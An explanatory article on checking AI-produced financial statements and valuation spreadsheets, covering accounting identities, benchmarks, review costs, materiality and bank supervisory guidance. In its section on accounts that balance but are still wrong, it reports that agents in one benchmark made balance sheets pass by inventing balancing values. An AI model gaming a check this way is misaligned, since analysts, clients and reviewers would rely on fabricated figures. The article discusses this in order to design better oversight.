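Analysts often have to judge a full set of accounts or a finished valuation model, with hundreds of figures, instead of a single answer. The figures in a full set of accounts constrain one another, so a reviewer can check them without a candidate answer. Companies record every transaction in at least two places, so changing one figure often breaks what accountants call an identity, an equation that links it to other figures.

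### Equations that must hold

One identity a program can check is that gross margin (sales less the cost of sales) minus operating expenses equals operating income. For Apple's fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars, that gives 195,201 − 62,151 = 133,050, which matches the operating income Apple reported. If a lost carry changed the operating expenses to 61,151, the program would find a $1 billion mismatch, but the mismatch wouldn't show which figure was wrong.

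Other identities link the balance sheet, the income statement and the cash flow statement. Correct accounts can seem to break most of them:

| Identity | Why correct accounts may seem to break it |
|---|---|
| Total assets = total liabilities + equity | Outside investors' stake in subsidiaries has its own line |
| Net income on the income statement = net income at the top of the cash flow statement | Only one of the figures includes outside investors' share of the profit |
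| Cash from operations, investing and financing = net change in cash | Exchange rates changed the value of foreign cash |
| Closing cash on the cash flow statement = cash on the balance sheet | The cash flow statement also counts restricted cash, which the company can't freely spend |
| Change in retained earnings = net income − dividends | The company also bought back shares |
| Opening balances = last year's closing balances | The company restated last year's accounts |

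Each identity takes about one line of code to test, but it is much harder to tell a real error from one of the exceptions in the second column.

### Fifteen rules and thirty rules

Panda's FinVerBench, a benchmark from May 2026, measures how well fixed rules and language models check financial statements. It is based on the annual filings of 43 large American companies. Software changed one figure at a time, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%, to produce 1,942 faulty sets of accounts alongside the 43 clean ones. With this method, called error injection, the tester knows exactly which figures are wrong and can measure both recall, the share of errors that a checker finds, and the false positive rate, the share of clean accounts that it flags.

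A checker with 15 fixed rules flagged none of the clean accounts and found 52.8% of the errors. It caught every mismatch between two statements, such as a changed net income, but only 31% of arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of errors in comparisons between years.

With a tolerance of 0.01%, the size of an error hardly affected whether the rules caught it. They caught even a 0.5% change in a figure they used, but missed a 20% change in a figure that no rule used. Loosening the tolerance to 5% lowered recall to 21.5% with no benefit, because there were already no false alarms.

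The rules raised no false alarms largely because of how the test was designed. Panda kept only rules that held exactly in the clean accounts, and filled some gaps in the data using the same identities, such as by calculating missing total liabilities as assets less equity. The 15 rules would probably raise some false alarms if applied to other companies.

With 30 rules, the checker found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, so its flags couldn't distinguish faulty accounts from correct ones. Some of the extra rules were valid only if the visible line items were complete, which they weren't. For example, one rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash used for investing. But companies also buy securities and other businesses, and the benchmark's data left out those purchases, so the two figures could differ by more than 1,000% in correct accounts.

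More rules can still help if each one has a complete list of components. The calculation links that VeriFin uses to find formulas provide such a list for many totals. If a component is missing from the data, the rule should return no verdict.

### Fourteen model reviewers

Panda also gave 105 sets of accounts, 43 clean and 62 faulty, to language models with a checklist of relationships to test. Fourteen models completed the test:

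| Reviewer | Faulty accounts flagged (of 62) | Clean accounts flagged (of 43) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed-rule checker, 15 rules | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 43 |

Nine of the fourteen model reviewers flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean accounts. Seven of those nine flagged every account in the test, and 59% of their alarms were correct only because 59% of the test accounts were faulty.

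The models' arithmetic was usually right. For example, GPT-4.1 correctly added the cash, receivables and inventory in Cisco's clean accounts to get $18.2 billion, but then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement didn't list. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real difference with a harmless explanation.

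The prompt made this mistake more likely. Its checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which is untrue for many companies. A model that applied this check literally would flag Apple's balance sheet every year. In September 2023, the three items came to $65,804 million, less than half of Apple's current assets of $143,566 million. Most of the rest was marketable securities and money owed by suppliers.

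It isn't clear how much of the problem a better prompt would fix. Panda wrote a version that tells models not to assume the visible items are complete, but didn't use it to compare the models. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set of accounts when it had no checklist, so the checklist can't be the only cause, at least for that model.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score partly reflects a flaw in the test. Raising a figure of $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a company would, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything in the unrounded test, correct or not, so a firm can't assume a reviewer will stay reliable after an upgrade.

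All these results come from one main prompt and a small sample, and the models had no tools. Panda doubts that a calculator would have helped, since the sums were already right. Access to the full filing might have helped, because a model could then look up Cisco's missing $16.8 billion.

### How to test a checker

Error injection works for any checker, whether it uses rules, a language model or both. With Apple's accounts, a test could go like this:

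1. Start from correct accounts and change a figure that the checker can see. FinVerBench originally included 119 errors in figures that its statements didn't show, and Panda had to leave these out when scoring the language models.

2. Round the changed figure to the precision of the statement. Adding 0.5% to Apple's research and development costs of 34,550 gives 34,722.75, which becomes 34,723. The two operating costs then add up to 62,324, which is 173 more than the printed total.

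3. In a second version, change the linked figures as well. If the total becomes 62,324 and operating income becomes 132,877, both equations hold again. Only a comparison with the filing, or with another statement that still has the old profit, can reveal the error.

4. Include plenty of clean accounts. With no false alarms in 43 clean cases, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 8.2% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 380 clean cases without a false alarm.

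5. Report recall and the false positive rate together, for each kind of error. It also helps to record whether the checker points to the right line. The 15-rule checker did so for only 63% of the errors it caught.

Most alarms are false when errors are rare, as with VeriFin's checks of GPT-5.5. If 20 of 1,000 sets of accounts contained an error, a reviewer with 79% recall and an 8.2% false positive rate would raise about 16 real alarms and 80 false ones.

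### What audit benchmarks add

An auditor also has to locate, explain and correct an error. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all of this with a benchmark they also presented as AuditBench. They took 371 statements from S&P 500 companies and had GPT-4 invent transactions that added up to each line. GPT-4 then inserted errors, such as a missing row, a wrong number or a liability listed among the assets.

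GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both correctly judged every clean and every faulty statement in the samples tested. The models had much more information here than in Panda's test, which seemed to show the opposite. They could compare each line with its transactions, so they didn't have to guess whether something was missing. GPT-3.5's perfect score also suggests that this part of the test was too easy.

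The later steps were harder. When a statement had one error, GPT-4 correctly identified the type of error 90% of the time and the affected row 74% of the time. The right accounting standard was the first search result in 26% of cases. GPT-4 completed the whole audit in 4.1% of cases with one error and 3.0% of cases with several.

Those last figures understate GPT-4's ability to find errors, because an audit counted as a success only if it had the right diagnosis, the right standard and an almost word-for-word match with the reference table.

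*FinAuditing* tests models on 1,102 cases from real company filings in which the automatic rules of the Data Quality Committee, an XBRL standards group, had found a fault. GPT-4o was right 91.8% of the time when given two related concepts and asked which of three faults applied. But when models had to list the wrongly tagged concepts in a filing without that help, none correctly identified one in more than 13% of cases.

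The best score for finding a reported value and recalculating it was 13.9%. This score is low partly because the top model, Fin-o1-14B, often failed to give its answer in the required form. The test also limited answers to 512 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

Fixed rules produced the answer key for *FinAuditing*, so ordinary code can find every error in it. A firm would do better to run those rules first and use a language model to explain what they flag. If it asks a model to apply rules, it should probably ask about one at a time. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models did well at checking a single accounting rule but much worse at finding several violations in the same statement.

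Language models have more to offer where no rule reaches, such as a report whose text gives growth of 10.9% while its table shows 5.7%. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, inserted 4,123 errors into 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, including contradictions of this kind. On errors that required financial reasoning, GPT-4o and human reviewers had opposite weaknesses:

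| Reviewer | Errors found | Alarms that were real |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |
| Human reviewers | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors, but a person would have to read nearly four alarms for each real one. An alarm counted as real only if it also named the right type of error, so some of the "false" alarms may have pointed to genuine mistakes. But GPT-4o had helped write the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

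### Checking a finished spreadsheet

Spreadsheet valuation models contain forecasts as well as reported figures, and the accounting identities must hold in every forecast year. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAUGE, a benchmark in which AI agents build a complete valuation model from three years of accounts. Code tests each workbook for eight serious faults, including a balance sheet that doesn't balance, cash that doesn't agree between statements, business segments that don't add up to the total, and forecasts typed in as fixed numbers instead of formulas.

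Any of these faults limits the workbook's score, however good the rest is. One workbook passed 96% of its individual checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. An ordinary average would have scored it 60 out of 100, and the limit reduced that to 40. The limit is sensible because an analyst can't rely on a valuation from a model that doesn't balance.

Lu and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 55 people:

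| Builder | Completed workbooks with a serious fault | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10% | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46% | 46.5 |
| Senior analysts | 17% | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts | 55% | 66.0 |
| Finance students | 74% | 43.2 |

Claude Fable 5 had fewer serious faults than the senior analysts but scored 35 points lower overall. Its workbooks were mechanically tidy, and it lost more points on judgements about the particular company. A firm that checked only the mechanical rules would have ranked it above every group of people in the study.

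Agents are weaker at repairing workbooks that someone else built. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), financial experts built workbooks from company filings and other public financial data, then put errors such as double counting and wrong cell references into 100 of them. These 100 workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and the instructions didn't say where the errors were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, corrected about half of the affected cells but fully repaired only 12 workbooks. The models often failed to inspect enough of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. After an agent's repair, a firm should therefore rerun every identity check and compare the cells that weren't supposed to change with their original versions.

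### Accounts that balance and are still wrong

An agent that knows about a check can satisfy it without fixing the error. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that agents often made balance sheets balance by adding implausible, invented values. For example, if assets exceed liabilities and equity by $300 million, adding a $300 million liability makes the sheet pass the check. A reviewer therefore also has to check where each balancing figure came from.

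An agent can also misread its instructions and still get the totals right. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, had agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, and the best agent met the standard for accuracy and quality on only 16% of them. Most of the numerical errors came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement. In one agent's spreadsheet, staff received a full month's salary twice a month. Another possible mistake in these tasks is to spread a cost of $100 a day evenly over twelve months, at $3,041.67 each. The yearly total of $36,500 is right, but January should be $3,100 and February $2,800.

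Fraud is even harder to detect, because the person committing it wants the accounts to balance. Suppose a company invents $10 million of sales on credit. Ignoring tax, its revenue, net income, receivables and retained earnings all rise by $10 million. The cash flow statement starts from the higher net income and subtracts the increase in receivables, so cash doesn't change. Every identity in the table above still holds. To find the fraud, someone has to look outside the statements, for example by asking the customers whether they owe the money.

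Language models don't yet seem to offer an easy way round this. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which draws on restated accounts and SEC enforcement cases, found that reasoning models did not consistently do better than others. It did not cover the largest open models or the newest commercial ones.

Valuations also depend on assumptions that have no single right value, so no identity can show which analyst's valuation is right. Lu and colleagues compared models that different professionals had built for the same company. The discount rates, which convert future cash into today's money, typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points, and the resulting share prices by 25%.

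GAUGE therefore checks some assumptions against the range that professionals use in the same industry. Lu and colleagues tested these ranges on companies they had not used to set them, and 81% of the professionals' values fell within the ranges. When they shifted those values by twice the typical disagreement between analysts, 66% fell outside. About a third of the shifted assumptions would still pass, and about a fifth of the genuine ones would need an explanation.

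## Deciding what to accept, reject or send to a person

Someone has to decide in advance what to do with a figure after each possible verdict from a check. Guan and colleagues follow a design that separates proposing an answer, certifying it and authorising its use. Under this design, certifying Apple's operating expenses as 62,151 does not authorise anyone to trade on that figure. FinVerify only certifies answers, so a firm that uses it has to write its own rules for authorising their use.

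If a firm uses accepted figures and sends everything else to a person, the reviewer's work will differ between rejections and abstentions. After a rejection, the reviewer has two figures to compare, such as 57,467 from the language model and 62,151 from the check, and may quickly see that one is from the wrong year. After an abstention, there may be no second figure, so the reviewer has to find the missing fact or formula. The firm should time the two tasks separately before estimating what a check will cost.

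A system with several checks also needs a rule for combining them. FinVerify accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. Suppose a fund tests a trading rule on past data to see what it would have done on 1 October 2025. Apple's fiscal year had ended by then, but the company didn't publish its results until the end of the month. A total of 62,151 passes the arithmetic check but fails the date check, so FinVerify would reject it. A system that averaged the two results might accept it.

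### How many reviews it takes to catch an error

Suppose that reviewers always judge rightly. Let $L$ be the cost of an undetected error and $R$ the cost of one review. If a check rejects $n$ answers, of which $c$ are wrong, it saves the firm $cL$ and costs it $nR$ in reviewers' time. Compared with accepting every answer, the check pays when

$$\frac{L}{R} > \frac{n}{c}$$

The right-hand side is the number of reviews needed to catch one error. Hall and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate it for VeriFin's verdicts on the 600 filing questions. The table excludes abstentions, and the rule does not account for the cost of running the check.

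| Model that answered | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 460 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482 | 73 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 231 | 63 | 1.3 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 107 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 46 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 37 | 13.3 |

If a review takes ten minutes and an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $10. The check on Qwen3-30B is then worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than about $13, and the check on GPT-5.5 if it costs more than about $133. A wrong figure in a rough internal note might cost less than $133, while one in a valuation sent to a client could easily cost more.

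The threshold for GPT-5.5 is uncertain because it is based on only three errors. If another 600 questions produced 37 false rejects again, the threshold would be 38 with one error and below 6 with eight.

GPT-5.5 got a larger share of the FinanceBench questions wrong, so the check is easier to justify there. VeriFin rejected five wrong answers and six right ones, so a person reviewing the rejections would check 2.2 answers for each error caught. It also abstained on 20 questions. If a person handled those as well, they would do 31 reviews to catch at most about ten errors, and the threshold would be at least 3.

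The same rule can show how much false rejects matter when two checks catch the same errors. FinDVer also accepted none of GPT-5.5's three wrong answers to the filing questions. But it rejected 237 answers, so a person would have to review an average of 79 answers for each error caught. The model judge rejected 45 answers and caught only two of the three errors.

The ratio alone isn't enough to choose between two checks when the stricter one catches more errors but needs more reviews. If a simple check rejected ten of GPT-5.5's answers and caught two errors, replacing it with VeriFin would catch one more error but require 30 more reviews. The switch would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than 30 reviews, even though VeriFin's own threshold is 13.

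### Reviewing answers that pass

Accepted answers can be wrong too. Reviewing them all is worthwhile when the share that are wrong is greater than $R/L$.

Guan and colleagues give an example from a dataset of AI agents doing financial analysis, in which only 46.8% of the agents' answers were right. The share was 56.4% among answers that a model judge accepted and 76.7% among those that FinVerify accepted. FinVerify's check is useful, but 23.3% of the answers it accepted were wrong, so reviewing them all is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a review. If an error costs as much as five reviews, for example, a person should check every answer, including the accepted ones.

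On the filing questions, FinVerify accepted 485 answers and one was wrong, so reviewing accepted answers there would save money if an error cost more than 485 reviews. VeriFin accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and none of its wrong ones, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.66%. At that rate, the threshold would be about 150 reviews. A wrong figure in a large automated trade could cost far more than that.

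A firm can reduce this uncertainty by reviewing a random sample of accepted answers. If it reviews 300 and all are right, the share of wrong answers among all accepted answers is probably no higher than 1.2%. The sample should come from the firm's own questions, since FinVerify's results on filings and on agents' answers differ so much.

### Small errors that change a decision

How much an error matters depends only partly on its size. Accountants call an error material if it would probably influence the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. The 5% tolerance in FINCHAIN comes from auditing, where it is a common rule of thumb for deciding which errors are immaterial.

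The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on a percentage threshold alone. In its example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4%, and management and the auditor conclude that they are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC's staff reject that reasoning. They allow a percentage as a first step, but write that relying exclusively on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

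According to the bulletin, a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, or conceals that a company missed analysts' forecasts. It can also be material if it affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or whether its managers receive a bonus. The bulletin gives the staff's views rather than Commission rules, and it concerns companies' own accounts, but an analyst who uses a model's figures faces much the same problem.

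The imaginary fund has a 15% limit on the ratio of operating expenses to sales, and Apple's ratio is 14.93%. Overstating Apple's operating expenses by $273 million, or 0.44%, would raise the ratio to the limit and wrongly exclude Apple. Understating them by $3 billion, or 4.8%, would lower the ratio to 14.21% and leave the decision unchanged.

A program can calculate this distance to the limit, but it has to do so separately for each decision, because one figure may be used in several. If a plausible error would move the figure across the limit, the program should send it to a person, however small the error is as a percentage. The SEC's bulletin gives the example of an adjustment to inventory that hardly affects profit but puts a company in breach of its loan agreement.

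Getting the direction of a change wrong can matter more than getting the amount wrong. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that was asked how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower interest rates. It correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6, then reported an increase of $6 million. Six million dollars is a small amount for a large bank, but the question was mainly about the direction. Another agent reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9% when it had risen by 65.6%.

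The tolerance also depends on how precisely the item can be measured. A company usually knows what it owes its suppliers, but can only estimate what it will pay if it loses a lawsuit. The bulletin treats a given deviation as more serious for the supplier debt than for the lawsuit. By the same logic, a total calculated from Apple's filed costs should match the filing up to rounding, while a forecast of next year's costs needs a range.

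Small errors can also add up. Under the bulletin, companies should consider each error separately and then all of them together. This is especially important when a program repeats the same mistake. If it omits the same type of cost from 200 companies' accounts, each company may look only slightly more profitable, but an investor comparing the whole group with another market could draw the wrong conclusion.

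Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because the people who made an error may be too ready to excuse it. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined letters between companies and the SEC. In most cases, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often in several periods and by a large margin. They usually admitted that it exceeded 5%. These cases may not be typical, because the SEC had raised questions about them, and some of the managers may have been right. Still, a firm has good reason to set its limits before it knows which errors will occur, and to have someone other than the figure's author apply them.

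### When the reviewer is wrong

The cost rule assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a reviewer recognises a wrong answer with probability $h$ and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability $g$. If the check rejects $c$ wrong answers and $f$ right ones, and each newly created error costs as much as an undetected one, the check pays when

$$\frac{L}{R} > \frac{c+f}{hc-gf}$$

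This requires $hc > gf$. Otherwise the reviewers create at least as many errors as they remove, so the check isn't worth paying for at any price.

If, for example, reviewers recognise 80% of wrong answers and spoil 5% of right ones, the threshold rises only from 1.3 to 1.6 for Qwen3-30B, but from 13 to 73 for GPT-5.5. The rise is larger for GPT-5.5 because the reviewers remove an average of 2.4 errors and create 1.85 new ones. If they spoiled more than 6.5% of the right answers, the check on GPT-5.5 would create more errors than it removed. A careful reviewer therefore matters most when the language model is already nearly always right.

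Evidence on how well people review financial figures is limited. In the test by He and colleagues, human reviewers found 44% of the errors inserted into financial documents. Those reviewers had to search whole documents, which is harder than judging one flagged figure, so someone reviewing VeriFin's rejections would probably find a larger share of the errors. Hall and colleagues and Guan and colleagues measured their programs' verdicts but did not test the people who would act on them.

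Psychologists have studied this problem in other settings. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching too soon.

GPT-5.5 made one error in 200 filing questions. At that rate, someone who read every answer would see errors even less often than the people in that experiment saw tools. Finding a wrong year in a table is a different task, so the 30% figure doesn't apply directly. But a firm can't assume that people told to "check everything" will catch every error.

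A reliable aid can also make people less watchful. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that told them when to respond and was usually right. When it failed to report an event, these students responded only 59% of the time, while students without the computer responded to 97% of the same events.

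A "Verified" label could have a similar effect on an analyst. It may also discourage the analyst from questioning things the check never tested, such as whether "operating expenses" was the right measure for the decision. False alarms can instead make reviewers too quick to dismiss rejections. After dismissing a dozen false ones, a reviewer may dismiss the thirteenth too, and for GPT-5.5 that could be the real error.

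### Making review easier and measuring it

Reviewers need to see the evidence behind a figure. For the Apple question, the screen should show the two cells in the income statement, their column heading, the formula and the program, not just the language model's explanation.

FinVerify keeps the kind of record a reviewer needs, listing the requirement that passed or failed, the rule the program applied, the source it consulted and the supporting passage. The software discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number it supposedly supports. The language model may still have attached the wrong period or unit to a quotation, so the reviewer should see the original table as well as the extracted label.

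The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. A firm could have them choose the year and line item before they see the model's answer, so that they have to read the filing instead of just agreeing with the model's figure. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for a client's valuation than for a routine lookup.

Firms can measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into their normal work, a practice called seeding. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to luggage scans. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving people short bursts of pictures in which tools, the objects they were searching for, were common, with feedback after each one.

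Seeding also makes errors less rare. If a firm added ten seeded errors to the 40 GPT-5.5 answers that VeriFin rejected, 13 of the 50 items would be wrong, or 26%, up from 7.5%. The seeds should resemble real mistakes, such as a total from the 2024 column, a missing minus sign or a lost carry. They should also include correct answers falsely marked as rejected, to measure how often reviewers change a correct figure to a wrong one.

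If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. The firm can use this rate to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they found 12 in the same period, there were probably about 15 in total. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, and it will be too low if they are harder to find.

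Someone must remove every seeded item before the figures leave the review system. The safest method is to keep the seeded items in a separate copy that can't feed a report or a trade.

### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors have long had guidance on models in the older sense of statistical and financial calculations that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and a third federal agency replaced their 2011 guidance.

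The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

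Both halves of a hybrid system can therefore fall outside the guidance. In VeriFin, the language model that reads the question is generative AI, and adding Apple's two costs is simple arithmetic. But a program that values Apple by discounting its future cash flows could count as a model, even though it runs by fixed rules, because it applies a financial theory to produce an estimate.

Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance states that supervisors won't criticise banks for failing to follow it, but under another footnote they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

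Some of its principles suit hybrid systems anyway. One is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A junior analyst who can't delay a client's report lacks that standing. According to the guidance, a sound model can also be risky if someone misuses it, and several models can fail together if they share data or assumptions. A library of formulas that every team in a bank uses would create that dependence.

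The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

In the meantime, the OCC has written a framework for its own examiners, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following an executive order from the autumn. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

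Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, with technical sophistication mattering less. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. So the same total for Apple may need few controls in an analyst's notes but many more in a trading system.

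*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains two kinds of human oversight in the framework. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an automated trade takes a fraction of a second, a person monitoring it may have the authority to stop it but no practical way to do so in time.

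The framework also suggests that banks consider whether they can reverse a decision, how much of it the system makes on its own, and how often rare but serious errors occur. It creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster notes, but banks can use it to anticipate what examiners may ask about.

Other American authorities are asking similar questions. Tolomia (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and that they had not required particular practices. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many too small to be the main audience for the April guidance.

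A listed company that uses AI to prepare its own accounts faces separate expectations. EY (2025) reports that SEC staff reminded auditors to understand and document the design of any AI model in a company's financial reporting controls, and stressed the importance of human oversight. A saved program with its inputs and sources would help auditors understand and document the design.

British guidance is broader. In principles that took effect in May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods don't count as models. These methods could include a large set of formal lending rules.

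The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Its provisions on human oversight mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and AI agents. They would require firms to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

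A bank shouldn't expect its supervisor to provide a detailed standard for checking a ratio, because supervisors' most urgent discussions are about other dangers. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. American regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Cyberattacks and rogue agents were prominent concerns.

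### An order of work

A team should start by measuring its current system. It can use past questions with known answers to count the model's errors and the correct answers that the check rejects, and it can time a few dozen reviews. It can then add safeguards as the stakes rise, with each level including all the safeguards from the levels below it.

1. For a lookup that an analyst will use privately, show the filed figure with its period, unit and a link to the table cell. If the fact is missing, the system should leave the answer blank. The analyst can check the source, so a separate reviewer is probably unnecessary.

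2. For a calculated figure in an internal document, have a tested program do the arithmetic and copy the result into the text. Save the program and its inputs. An automatic check against the filing is cheap enough to run on every figure, and the analyst can look at the rejections.

3. Before a figure goes to a client, someone other than its author should review the rejections and abstentions, along with a random sample of accepted answers. That person also needs to read the sentence around the figure. One of the agents that Guan and colleagues studied correctly calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, then called this the majority.

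4. For published accounts or reports to a regulator, add the identity checks on the full statements and have a qualified person approve each formula and each exception. Seed known errors to measure the reviewers. Small differences need an explanation if they affect a trend, a legal requirement or a loan agreement.

5. Before a system makes trades or credit decisions automatically, run it for a trial period in which it records what it would have done but takes no action. People can then compare its choices with their own. Once it goes live, the program should act only if every required check passes and the figure is well clear of the decision limit. A loan applicant with a debt ratio of 39.9% and a limit of 40% should go to a person.

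At this last level, the team also has to decide what happens when a check is inconclusive, because waiting can cause harm. A fund that postpones a sale may lose money, and an applicant may lose a house because a bank took too long to decide. Each automated decision therefore needs a deadline, a named person who takes over when the check is inconclusive, and a limit on how much money the system can commit before that person responds.
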